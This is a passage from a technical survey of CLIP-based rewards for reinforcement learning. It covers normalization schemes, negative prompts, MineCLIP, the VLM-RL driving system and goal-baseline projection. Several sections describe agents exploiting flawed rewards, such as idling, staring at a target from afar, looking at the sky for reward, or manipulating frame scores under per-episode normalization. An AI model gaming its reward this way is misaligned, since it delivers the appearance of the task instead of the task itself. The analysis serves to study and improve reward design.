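where clip replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. *VLM-RL* (2024), on autonomous driving, applies this to a score that compares a sentence about a clear road with one about a collision. The bounds, found by trial, are −0.03 and 0, so the stretch is about 33-fold. The result then sets a target speed: the car earns most when it drives at r′ times its maximum speed. With such a design the choice of bounds is part of the task, since moving them changes how fast the car should go.

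With clipping, the formula also no longer has the form a·r + c. All scores above u earn the same reward, so an agent gains no further reward by improving past u. If the bounds are too wide, the rescaled rewards still span a narrow range.

One way to choose the bounds is to measure them on reference data. Gumbsch and colleagues did this for RoboCLIP, Sontakke and colleagues' method for scoring a whole video against a demonstration. RoboCLIP's scores for successful runs of the same simulated task differed by up to three orders of magnitude. CLIP cosines vary far less, whereas RoboCLIP uses plain dot products, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors. For each task, Gumbsch and colleagues scored every possible 32-frame clip from three demonstrations, then set l to the 5th percentile of the scores and u to the 95th.

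The rescaled rewards suited the learning algorithm, but the agents still failed. In four robot-arm tasks, such as closing a box and pushing a mug under a coffee machine, agents trained on RoboCLIP rewards had no meaningful success, while agents trained on the true reward reached peak success rates of 60–80%. The benchmark did not include a RoboCLIP agent with unscaled rewards, so it cannot show whether rescaling helped. One weakness of the procedure is that all the reference clips come from successful runs, so the lower bound reflects the weakest moments of a success rather than the typical score of a failure.

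*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a related reward based on the distance d between an image embedding and the embeddings of successful end states. The score is exp(−d/τ), where the designers choose τ for each task on separate data and fix it before learning begins. The paper cautions that this score is not a probability of success, although it lies between 0 and 1. A rescaled CLIP score is not a probability either, and a value of 0.8 only shows where the similarity falls between the two bounds used for rescaling.

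### Running statistics

When no reference data exist, the program can estimate the typical score during training. *Found-RL* (2026), another driving system, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of its CLIP-based score and pays

r = r_env + λ · clip((r_CLIP − μ)/σ, −1, 1)

where r_env is the simulator's own reward and λ a weight. The bonus is positive when the car's current action scores better than its average so far. With this reward, an agent completed 57% of its test drives, compared with 38% for the same learning algorithm without CLIP. The gain belongs to the whole design, including a large set of prompts about speeds and maneuvers, and the comparison does not isolate the normalization.

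Running statistics don't depend on later scores, so the program can compute each reward immediately. However, the reward for a given picture changes over time. Suppose the average score is 0.235 with a standard deviation of 0.010. A frame with a score of 0.250 then gets the full bonus of 1. Once the agent has learned to average 0.250, the same frame gets 0. Algorithms that learn from stored experience will mix old and new rewards for the same picture unless the program recomputes them. In tasks that can end early, the moving mean also shifts the offset, with the effects described above.

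An agent that follows many instructions needs separate normalization statistics for each, because typical CLIP scores differ between prompts. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. With shared statistics, images for prompts with generally high scores would receive a bonus regardless of image quality.

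### Normalizing within an episode

Per-episode normalization takes its bounds from the episode itself. The min-max version is

r̂ₜ = (rₜ − minⱼ rⱼ) / (maxⱼ rⱼ − minⱼ rⱼ + ε)

where j runs over all frames of the episode and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The worst frame gets 0 and the best about 1. No reference data are necessary, and a shift that affects the whole episode equally, such as a different camera position, drops out.

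There is little evidence that this works as a training reward. There seem to be no published agents trained on CLIP scores with per-episode min-max normalization, and so no ablations. The formula above comes from *TOPReward*, in which Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) score robot videos by the log-probability that a video-language model assigns to the statement that the task is complete. They normalize within episodes to plot and evaluate progress, and state that the normalized score is not their online reward. They use the raw score to tell successful episodes from failed ones.

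Normalizing each episode's scores to run from 0 to 1 can hide the difference between success and failure. Suppose the score rises evenly over five frames, from 0.22 to 0.28 in a successful episode and from 0.22 to 0.23 in a failed one. After normalization, both episodes earn a total reward of 2.5. The failed episode can even earn more than the successful one. If its score jumps to 0.23 in the second frame and stays there, its rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 4.

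The agent can also increase its total reward by lowering the score of one frame. If the robot in the successful episode starts out of view and the first score is 0.10 instead of 0.22, the rewards for the frames in between move closer to 1 and the total rises from 2.5 to 3.5. A robot that kneels throughout the episode has an almost constant score, so its rewards are tiny fluctuations stretched to the full range from 0 to 1.

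The reward for a frame also depends on later frames. In the five-frame episode, the crouch in frame 3 gets a reward of 0.67. If the last frame had scored 0.300 instead of 0.250, the same crouch would have got 0.25. Standard algorithms are designed for rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Here the reward depends on the whole episode, so a network that receives only the current state cannot predict it well. Having to wait until the episode ends to compute rewards is a smaller problem, since many algorithms can add them to stored transitions afterwards.

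*SRPO* (2025), a method for training robot policies, scales successful and failed runs differently when it compares progress curves. It measures the distance between embeddings. In a successful run, the frame with the smallest distance gets 1, but in a failed run only a distance of zero would, so a failure that makes little progress keeps a low score. This requires knowing which runs failed and having a natural maximum for the scale. CLIP lacks such a maximum because matching pictures and sentences come nowhere near a cosine of 1. With 1 as the upper bound, the successful episode above would end at 0.08 and the failed one at 0.01, which is the right order but again a narrow range.

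The z-score version, which subtracts the episode's mean and divides by its standard deviation, is a worse reward than min-max. The z-scores of any episode add up to zero, so without discounting every episode has a return of zero. With discounting, early frames count more, so the agent gets the highest return if its score starts high and then falls. At γ = 0.95, the z-scored five-frame episode has a return of −0.23, compared with +0.22 when it is played backwards, from kneeling to standing.

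Normalizing across episodes avoids this. *SeekJudge* runs eight attempts at the same goal, gives each a single score Rᵢ, and trains on (Rᵢ − mean)/std, with the mean and standard deviation computed over the eight. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses the same formula for robots. A run that reaches 0.28 still scores higher than one that reaches 0.23, and a frame's reward doesn't rise because another frame in the episode scored badly. But if all eight attempts fail and their scores differ only by chance, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences too, so the agent learns from noise.

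### The five frames after rescaling

The table applies four of these methods to the five-frame episode. The bounds of 0.20 and 0.30 are made up and stand for any fixed or calibrated pair.

| Frame | What it shows | Raw score | × 2.5 | Bounds 0.20–0.30 | Min-max | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.220 | 0.550 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.75 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | 0.245 | 0.613 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
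| 3 | Crouching | 0.240 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.235 | 0.588 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.17 |

Min-max scaling spreads the rewards most widely between 0 and 1, but standing after the camera shift earns 0.83 and kneeling against the changed background only 0.50. The frames have the same order in the other columns, because within an episode each method gives a higher reward for a higher raw score. Ranking frame 4 above frame 2 requires information that s·g does not contain, such as the similarity to the baseline prompt.

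## Comparing the goal prompt with other prompts

A high raw score can mean that the robot is kneeling, or that the camera angle raises the score of any sentence about a robot. One way to tell these apart is to score the same image against other sentences too and see how far the goal prompt is ahead. The usual formula is the softmax from CLIP's training, applied to a short list of prompts:

p(s) = exp(s·g/τ) / Σₗ exp(s·l/τ)

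The sum covers the goal prompt g and one or more negative prompts, which describe something other than the goal. The reward p is the goal prompt's share of the sum, so it lies between 0 and 1.

### What cancels and what remains

Suppose a camera shift adds the same amount c to the image's similarity with every prompt. As in CLIP's training loss, this amount cancels:

exp((s·g + c)/τ) / Σₗ exp((s·l + c)/τ) = exp(s·g/τ) / Σₗ exp(s·l/τ)

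The amount c can differ from frame to frame, so subtracting a constant from the raw score could not achieve this.

The temperature τ deals with the narrow range. At τ = 0.01, a goal prompt that leads a single negative by 0.03 gets p = 0.95. The effect also depends on the number of negatives. If k of them all trail the goal prompt by d, then

p = 1 / (1 + k·exp(−d/τ))

With 31 negatives, the same lead of 0.03 gives only 0.39. A temperature that suits two prompts may therefore be too high for 32.

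Comparing prompts does not remove differences in their typical scores. If CLIP typically scores "a humanoid robot" 0.01 higher than "a humanoid robot kneeling" on pictures of every kind, this offset lowers the goal prompt's logit by one relative to the other prompt's in every frame. With two prompts, the offset does not change the order of the frames, but it means that p = 0.5 is not an even chance that the robot is kneeling.

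### Two prompts and the five frames

With the baseline prompt b as the only negative, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s·g/τ) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·g − s·b)/τ))

This is the prompt contrast divided by τ and then passed through a sigmoid. Projecting the image embedding onto the direction from b to g also uses this contrast. The table shows the sigmoid's values for the five-frame episode at four temperatures.

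| Frame | What it shows | s·g − s·b | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | −0.010 | 0.498 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | −0.010 | 0.498 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.000 |
| 3 | Crouching | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.020 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.000 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.020 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.000 |

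At τ = 0.01, kneeling receives a reward of 0.88 against either background, and standing receives 0.27 from either camera position. The raw score ranked frame 2 above frame 4. The EPIC distance to human labels falls from 0.57 to 0.24, and most of the remaining error comes from the crouch.

The example favors the method because its camera shift raises both similarities by exactly 0.025, so the shift cancels out. If the shift had raised s·b by only 0.015, the contrast in frame 2 would be 0 and standing would earn a reward of 0.50. A small temperature magnifies any difference left by the shift as much as it magnifies progress.

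Research on photo quality, where human ratings are available, gives some evidence for pairing prompts. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, found that similarity to "Good photo." alone agreed poorly with human ratings, and that a softmax over "Good photo." and "Bad photo." agreed much better. Comparing two prompts removes what they share, but the result still depends heavily on which two are used. In the final version of their method, which also drops the image encoder's information about position, the rank correlation with the ratings in one large collection was 0.70. It fell to 0.54 with "High quality" and "Low quality" as the adjectives, and to 0.12 when they put "good" and "bad" into the template "A photo of [text]."

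Wang and colleagues' formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. This does not affect how photos are ranked, because with two prompts the order depends only on the contrast. If the formula were used as a reward in the five-frame episode, however, the rewards would span less than 0.01.

### MineCLIP's reward

The best-known reward of this kind comes from MineCLIP, the model that Fan and colleagues trained on Minecraft videos. It compares the last 16 frames of the agent's view with the goal prompt and N − 1 negatives, and the reward is

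r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the goal prompt's softmax share. The negatives are other things an agent might do in the game. For "shear a sheep", they include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". These are useful choices because the game places sheep, cows and pigs near the agent, and acting on the wrong animal counts as failure.

If the model scored all N prompts equally, each would get a share of 1/N. Subtracting this chance level makes the reward zero in that case. The cutoff at 0 discards shares below chance, which Fan and colleagues consider too uncertain to use.

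They called this the "direct" form and compared it with two others. The "naive" form uses P itself as the reward. The "delta" form uses the change in P since the previous step, which makes the reward a difference in potential. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Direct | Naive | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
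| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The results vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation for milking is 37 points), but for hunting a cow the gap is too large to be noise. The small change to the formula has a surprisingly large effect, possibly because the naive reward is positive at every step. This favors idling when an episode can end early, as it does in the sheep-hunting task once the agent kills any animal. The direct form weakens this incentive because it gives no reward at many steps. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their agents also received a reward for success, which should discourage delay.

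The direct form has its own weakness when the target stays still. When the goal was to find a portal, agents could learn to stare at it from a distance instead of approaching. Fan and colleagues therefore used the delta form for their four creative tasks, such as finding an ocean or digging a hole. They report that the delta form worked better on these tasks, but the table above covers only the animal tasks.

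Later Minecraft projects kept the direct form. *RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used 31 negative prompts from the game's list of tasks and a reward of max(p − 1/32, 0). It also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the target, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompt comparison. A baseline agent trained on the MineCLIP reward almost never succeeded at tasks with several stages, such as crafting a bucket and then milking a cow. With crafting steps written by people, it succeeded 46% of the time.

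Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that MineCLIP's reward is about equally high whenever the target animal is in view, which is a problem when the animal runs away and the agent has to chase it. A softmax can magnify small differences between similarities, but it doesn't help when progress barely changes them. With the released MineCLIP model, Jiang and colleagues' agents successfully hunted a cow in 11.6% of trials and a pig in 1.5%. The cow figure is far below Fan and colleagues' 83.5%, though the two groups trained their agents differently. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new model, CLIP4MC, so that a clip's similarity to its caption rises with the size of the target on screen. With the same reward formula, success rose to 39.8% for cows and 30.6% for pigs. Part of the gain comes from cleaner training videos,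 since a MineCLIP model trained on those videos reached 17.3% and 14.1%.

A simpler alternative is to subtract a constant from the MineCLIP score. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) subtracts 21 from a smoothed score, multiplies the result by 0.005 and gives a reward only when the score reaches a new high for the episode. This method needs no negative prompts, but it still rewards a change of scene that raises the score of every prompt.

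### A weighted difference for driving

The driving system *VLM-RL* compares two prompts without a softmax. Its reward starts from

R = α(s·g) − β(s·n), with α + β = 1

where g stands for "The road is clear with no car accidents" and n for "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". Both weights are 0.5, so R is half the difference between the two similarities. It puts frames in the same order as a two-prompt softmax, and anything that adds equally to both similarities cancels. With unequal weights, a share α − β of any common shift would remain. At 0.7 and 0.3, for example, 40% of a camera effect would still reach the reward.

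The difference can separate two images that are equally similar to the goal sentence, and *DriveVLM-RL*, which presents the successor system, argues that it therefore always discriminates better than a single score. But the difference can also be equal for two images whose similarity to the goal sentence differs. This helps in frames 1 and 2 of the example, but is a disadvantage when the agent makes progress that raises both similarities.

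In test drives, cars trained with the full VLM-RL reward, which uses both a positive and a negative sentence, completed 93% of their routes. Cars trained with only the positive sentence completed 75%, and those trained with only the negative one completed 77%. The average speed at collision was 0.02 km/h with both sentences, 1.47 km/h with only the positive one, and 0.94 km/h with only the negative one.

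These results favor the comparison, but the rescaling step makes them hard to interpret. VLM-RL clips R to the range from −0.03 to 0, then uses it to set the car's target speed. Similarity to the positive sentence alone is normally well above 0, so with these bounds it would give the top reward in every frame and the target speed would never change. If the one-sentence versions used other bounds, the gap may partly reflect how well those bounds fit.

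VLM-RL also did far better than several earlier CLIP rewards, including a thresholded softmax and a projection. Cars trained with those earlier rewards averaged about 0.5 km/h or less and completed no routes. The comparison is weak evidence about the formulas, because the VLM-RL reward also uses the car's speed, heading and position in the lane. LORD, an earlier method whose reward is 1 minus the similarity to a collision sentence, also completed no routes by itself, but completed 67% once a reward for speed was added. *DriveMind* (2025), a related driving system, notes that a softmax over prompts does not directly capture how a car can move.

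### Negatives that are too easy or too close

The negative prompts determine what the reward measures. Suppose the only negative in the five-frame episode is "a bowl of fruit", with a similarity of 0.15 to every frame. At τ = 0.01, the reward is 0.999 for standing in frame 1 and 0.99995 for kneeling in frame 5, so the agent gets almost the full reward in both frames just because a robot is visible. The comparison also no longer removes camera effects, because a camera shift that makes the robot easier to see barely changes the score for fruit.

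A long list of random tasks can make a poor set of negative prompts. If the goal is to milk a cow and most negatives are about other animals or objects, an image may match the goal prompt best just because it shows a cow. "Hunt a cow" is a much better negative because it also mentions a cow and differs from the goal only in the action.

Negatives can also be too close to the goal. A paraphrase such as "a robot on its knees" should score about the same as the goal prompt, which limits p to about 0.5 however well the robot kneels. With three such paraphrases, the limit is about 0.25. Random sampling from a list of tasks can produce near-duplicates. Baumli and colleagues, who threshold the softmax share, sample their negatives from the task list once and then keep them fixed. The reward for a given image therefore at least stays the same throughout training.

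CLIP may barely distinguish a negative from the goal, even when the negative is clearly wrong to a person. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares 22,000 images with their real captions and with altered ones. The median similarity was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. In about three quarters of the pairs, the drop was less than 0.008, which at τ = 0.01 would give the real caption a share of less than 0.69. However, in 43% of pairs the altered words come after the 77 tokens that CLIP accepts, so CLIP never received them, a problem that short prompts avoid.

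CLIP seems to detect some differences between prompts more easily than others. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025), a paper on image generation, reports a small test with ten prompts about numbers of objects, where CLIP consistently scored prompts with the right count higher. Swapped attributes are harder for CLIP, and Koishigarina and colleagues found near-chance results on them. If the negative prompt differs from the goal prompt only in such a swap, the contrast is mostly noise, and a small τ turns that noise into large rewards.

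DriveVLM-RL generates some of its negatives during training. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal in the camera image, a larger vision-language model describes the current risk, for instance "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the image with this description and with the fixed sentence about a clear road. This makes the negative relevant to the scene, but because the description comes from the image, it should match the image well even when the danger is small. Typical scores also differ between sentences, so a change of wording can change the reward even if the traffic stays the same.

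### Frames that match no prompt

The softmax shares always add up to 1, even if none of the prompts fits the image. Suppose the robot leaves the picture and the similarities fall to 0.12 for "a humanoid robot kneeling" and 0.10 for "a humanoid robot". The contrast is 0.020, so at τ = 0.01 the reward for the empty room is 0.88, the same as for kneeling. The raw score would have been very low, but taking the difference cancels the drop shared by both similarities, just as it cancels the camera effect.

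An agent may find such frames by trial and error. Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of behavior in a chicken-hunting task. Agents trained with the released MineCLIP model kept looking at the sky, apparently because it gave them a high reward, and never succeeded. The researchers attribute this to mismatched videos and captions in MineCLIP's training data. Their agents trained on the cleaned data did better, which supports this view. But a softmax would make such an error worse, particularly if no prompt describes an empty sky, because the probabilities must sum to one across the prompts even when none of them fits the frame.

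Subtracting 1/N only partly prevents rewards for irrelevant pictures. For example, an irrelevant picture's similarities to 32 prompts can vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 0.01. At τ = 0.01, this variation alone puts about three in ten of the prompts above the chance level of 1/32. If the goal prompt is one of them, the picture produces a reward.

A designer can add negative prompts for such cases. If "an empty room" scores 0.20 on the frame without the robot, the goal prompt's share drops from 0.88 to about 0.0003. But this works only for situations the designer has thought of. The designer can also give the softmax reward only when the raw score is above some minimum, but near that minimum the reward is again sensitive to camera and background.

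### Prompts with "not" and "no"

The easiest way to write a negative is to add "not" to the goal prompt. *PromptMagician* (2023), a text-to-image prompting tool, does this when a user names a quality to rate images on but gives no opposite. CLIP handles negation badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tests models on multiple-choice questions with four captions, some of which contain negation. Most models scored at or slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. SigLIP did no better than CLIP.

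One likely cause is the training data. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions in pretraining data contain a negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that these captions often do not match their pictures. A caption that mentions kneeling nearly always comes with a picture of someone kneeling. The prompt "a humanoid robot not kneeling" will therefore probably score high on a picture of a kneeling robot too, so using it as the negative prompt would be like using a paraphrase of the goal.

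The positive sentence in VLM-RL, "The road is clear with no car accidents", has the same weakness. It mentions the event it rules out, so a crash may raise its similarity to the image and shrink the difference between its similarity and that of the collision sentence. VLM-RL does not test "The road is clear" alone.

Some methods improve CLIP's handling of negation without retraining it. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction in CLIP's embedding space that is associated with negation, and used it to steer the model toward treating "no" correctly. *Not Just What's There* instead adds separate components and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. For a reward, it is simpler to describe the alternative directly, as in "a humanoid robot standing", though one such description does not cover all the other ways of not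 kneeling.

### Saturation

A small temperature spreads the rewards out, but it can also push them all toward 0 or 1. For two prompts, the slope of p with respect to the prompt contrast is p(1 − p)/τ. At τ = 0.01, the slope is 25 when p = 0.5, about 10 when p = 0.88 and only about 1 when p = 0.99. Where the slope is nearly flat, further progress barely raises the reward. This doesn't stop training directly, because the learning algorithm does not differentiate through CLIP.

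In the five-frame episode, τ = 0.001 gives crouching a reward of 0.993 and kneeling 1.000, so an agent that crouches gains little by kneeling. Standing gets a reward of 0.00005, and bending the knees slightly, which raises the contrast by 0.001, increases the reward only to 0.00012. The reward changes quickly only around a contrast of 0. That point depends on the typical scores of the two prompts, so it may not match any important stage of the task.

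Using the contrast itself as the reward, as in the linear form, avoids this flattening as long as the contrast has no bounds. VLM-RL shows the score during a simulated side collision for several sizes of CLIP. It stayed around −0.02 with the smallest model but fell to −0.14 with the largest. Because the lower bound is −0.03, every score from −0.03 down to −0.14 gives the same reward, and the agent loses most of the larger model's clearer signal. DriveVLM-RL gives bounds of −0.1 and 0.2 for its combined score. This range is ten times as wide and would keep most of such a drop, but a small difference between two frames then has only a tenth of the effect on the reward.

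## Projecting onto the direction from baseline to goal

A two-prompt softmax discards anything that changes both similarities equally, even if it matters for the task. In October 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularization, a reward with an adjustable setting for how much of this shared part to discard. *VLM-RM* (2023), FAR AI's summary of the work, presents it as optional, and the original paper's best-known results do not use it.

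### The formula

For kneeling, the goal prompt is again "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline prompt "a humanoid robot". The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

Here s, g and b are the embeddings of the image, the goal prompt and the baseline prompt, each of length 1. The projection proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The strength α, between 0 and 1, sets how far s moves toward proj(s). The reward is 1 minus half the squared distance from the resulting point to g.

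At α = 0 the image embedding stays where it is, and the formula gives the raw score:

1 − ½‖s − g‖² = 1 − ½(2 − 2s·g) = s·g

At α = 1 the image embedding moves all the way to the line, so only its position along the line affects the reward.

### What the projection removes

Let d = g − b be the direction from baseline to goal. Any image embedding can then be written as

s = b + t·d + e

where t is the position along the line (0 at the baseline prompt, 1 at the goal prompt) and e is the remainder, at right angles to d. The projection drops e, so proj(s) = b + t·d. Putting this into the formula gives

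α(b + t·d) + (1 − α)(b + t·d + e) − g = −(1 − t)·d + (1 − α)·e

Because d and e are at right angles, the squared length of this vector is the sum of two squares:

R = 1 − ½[(1 − t)²‖d‖² + (1 − α)²‖e‖²]

The first term is the remaining distance along the line, and the second is the distance from the line. In frame 1 of the five-frame episode, where the robot is standing, the second term accounts for 96% of the squared distance between s and g when α = 0, and raising α shrinks this term.

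The position t comes from the dot product of s − b with d, divided by ‖d‖² = 2(1 − g·b):

t = ½ + (s·g − s·b) / (2(1 − g·b))

This expression depends on the image only through the prompt contrast, s·g − s·b. At α = 1, the reward depends only on t and increases with t while t is below 1, so in that range it ranks frames exactly as the two-prompt softmax does.

The reward falls again once t exceeds 1, because the projected image has passed the goal. When g·b = 0.90, this happens only if the contrast is above 0.10, which is five times the value for kneeling in the example. But if the prompts are so similar that g·b = 0.98, that threshold drops to 0.02, and a frame with a contrast of 0.03 gets the same reward as one with 0.01.

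### Intermediate strengths

For values of α between 0 and 1, the formula has a simpler form. The squared distance ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2s·g, and it is also the sum of (1 − t)²‖d‖² and ‖e‖². Using this to eliminate ‖e‖² gives

R = w·(s·g) + (1 − w)·R₁, with w = (1 − α)²

where R₁ is the reward at α = 1. The regularized reward is thus a weighted average of the raw score and the fully projected one. The square makes the raw score's weight fall quickly: at α = 0.5 it is only a quarter. If a camera shift raises both similarities by the same amount, R₁ stays the same, and a share w of the shift reaches the reward.

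For small contrasts, R₁ is close to a constant plus half the prompt contrast, so the regularized reward is almost the same as the weighted difference in the driving system VLM-RL, with weights of (1 + w)/2 on the goal prompt and (1 − w)/2 on the other prompt. At α = 0.4, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32.

The line in the formula must pass through b and g. If the code instead projects onto a parallel line through the origin, the reward at α = 1 differs only by a constant. At intermediate values of α, however, a share 1 − α of a common shift reaches the reward instead of (1 − α)². At α = 0.5, that is half of the shift rather than a quarter.

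The table applies the formula to the five-frame episode with g·b = 0.90. It adds the empty room from the softmax example as a sixth frame, with similarities of 0.12 and 0.10.

| Frame | What it shows | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | 0.245 | 0.506 | 0.709 | 0.854 | 0.970 |
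| 3 | Crouching | 0.240 | 0.505 | 0.712 | 0.859 | 0.977 |
| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.235 | 0.505 | 0.714 | 0.864 | 0.984 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.250 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.867 | 0.984 |
| 6 | Empty room | 0.120 | 0.431 | 0.673 | 0.846 | 0.984 |

At α = 1, the first five frames are in the right order, and the EPIC distance between their rewards and human labels falls from 0.57 to 0.23. But the rewards span an even narrower range than the raw scores, 0.014 compared with 0.030. The narrower range does not affect the EPIC distance.

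The rewards also include a much larger constant. With γ = 0.95, a 1% error in the predicted return is now about 0.2, while kneeling one step later lowers the return by only 0.014. So the projected reward needs rescaling at least as much as the raw score.

The empty room shows why an intermediate α can be better than either extreme. At α = 1, it gets the same reward as kneeling. When α is below about 0.65, the raw score has enough weight to keep the empty room's reward below that of standing. The first five frames are ranked correctly only when α is at least about 0.25. These limits depend on invented numbers, and a different scene would have different limits or possibly no range that works.

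Rocamonde and colleagues argue more generally for intermediate values of α, because the direction between two sentences may not capture everything relevant to the task. For example, a good kneeling pose might raise the similarity to both sentences, and full projection would discard the shared part of that gain. They therefore treat α as a setting to tune, and report that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1 and that the exact choice made little difference. But tuning α properly requires labeled images or a true reward, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

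### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried the method on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline prompt was "pole and cart". In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the goal prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline prompt was "a car in the mountain".

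Before training any agents, they plotted the reward against the pole's angle and the car's position. In CartPole the reward peaked at the upright position for every α, so regularization made little difference. In MountainCar the peak was roughly in the right place, but the rest of the curve gave poor guidance. They made a second version of MountainCar with realistic textures on the car and the mountain. With both the textures and regularization, the reward rose much more steadily toward the flag, and at high α its curve resembled the slope of the hill.

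They then trained agents for 3 million steps. For most values of α, the agents reached 100% success in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar. Training failed in the MountainCar without textures. They attribute the failure to the default picture being too abstract for CLIP, whose training images are mostly more realistic.

These runs are better evidence for using realistic pictures than for using regularization. CartPole already had a good reward without regularization (α = 0), and success at most settings does not show which setting is best. MountainCar was also easier than it may seem, because the car stayed at the flag once it got there, so the agent did not have to learn to stop.

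The appendix mentions a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive reward for reaching the flag, but it is unclear whether the agents received these rewards during training. The rewards are probably the simulators' own and used only for evaluation, since the paper elsewhere describes training on CLIP rewards. If the agents did receive them during training, the 100% figures would be much weaker evidence about CLIP.

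### Kneeling and the other humanoid poses

To test regularization on the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues chose the training run that earned the highest CLIP reward with their largest encoder, and collected images from every saved version of the policy. One of them labeled each image as kneeling or not kneeling. They then computed the EPIC distance between these labels and the rewards from four encoders: OpenAI's RN50 and three models from the open-source project OpenCLIP (ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, from smallest to largest).

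Regularization reduced the distance for all four encoders, most for the small ones. This is direct evidence that the projection removes some of the irrelevant variation in real CLIP scores. However, all the images come from an agent trained to maximize the largest encoder's score. An agent trained on a regularized reward, or with a smaller encoder, might find other poses that its reward scores too highly, and the test images would not include them.

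The three smaller encoders failed as training rewards at α = 0, and the paper does not report whether regularization would have changed this.

The main results come from eight humanoid tasks. The agents reached 100% success on five of them (kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits), 64% on hands on hips, and 0% on crossed arms and standing on one leg. For each task, a human rater watched 100 episodes from the policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and an episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. All eight tasks used α = 0, which turns off goal-baseline regularization, so the five successes are evidence for the raw score of a large encoder and not for the regularization.

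Regularization did not help on the three tasks with room for improvement. Performance was about the same with α = 0.2 as without it, and got worse with 0.4 and 0.6. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that the method may mainly help smaller encoders, or that the improvement in the reward was too small to affect training. They also think the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible, in which case no reward would help.

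The baseline prompt may be part of the problem. All eight tasks used "a humanoid robot", while the goal for crossed arms was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". The direction between these two prompts includes standing up as well as crossing the arms, so a robot that stands with its arms at its sides may already have a high prompt contrast. The baseline "a humanoid robot standing up" would isolate the arms better, although CLIP might still not detect that they are crossed. The paper does not test this baseline.

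Changing the images had a much clearer effect. In the original simulator, 36% of kneeling episodes succeeded. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and moving the camera to a fixed position with a better view raised it to 100%. Regularization could not improve on that, so for the humanoid, the abstract's claim that a second prompt can improve performance rests on the EPIC distances.

### Displacement rewards

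Cui and colleagues had used the direction from baseline to goal a year and a half earlier, in a framework called ZeST. They measured how far the image had moved from the first frame of the episode and compared this displacement with the one between two descriptions of the task. In its simplest form, with s₀ for the embedding of the first frame, the reward is

(s − s₀)·(g − b)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

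(s − s₀)·(g − b) = (s·g − s·b) − (s₀·g − s₀·b)

This reward is the prompt contrast minus its starting value. In the five-frame episode the starting contrast is −0.010, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.030. They rank the frames in the same order as the projection formula at α = 1, but have about twice the range and no large constant.

The starting value is the same for every frame of an episode, and the agent cannot influence it. In episodes of fixed length, the displacement reward therefore has the same best policy as the contrast itself. Its advantage is in comparing episodes. If a different camera position raises the contrast by 0.01 throughout an episode, subtracting the first frame's contrast removes that increase.

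The subtraction also sets the reward for staying at the start to zero, which weakens the incentive to idle in tasks that can end early. However, it makes every reward depend on the first frame. If a passing shadow gives that frame unusually low contrast, all later frames get extra reward. A robot that starts in a kneeling position also gets no reward for staying there, even if kneeling is the goal.

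Cui and colleagues did not actually use the plain dot product. They tried the cosine between the two displacements and the straight-line distance between them. Neither is equivalent to the prompt contrast, because both also depend on how much the image has changed overall. The cosine is

(s − s₀)·(g − b) / (‖s − s₀‖ ‖g − b‖)

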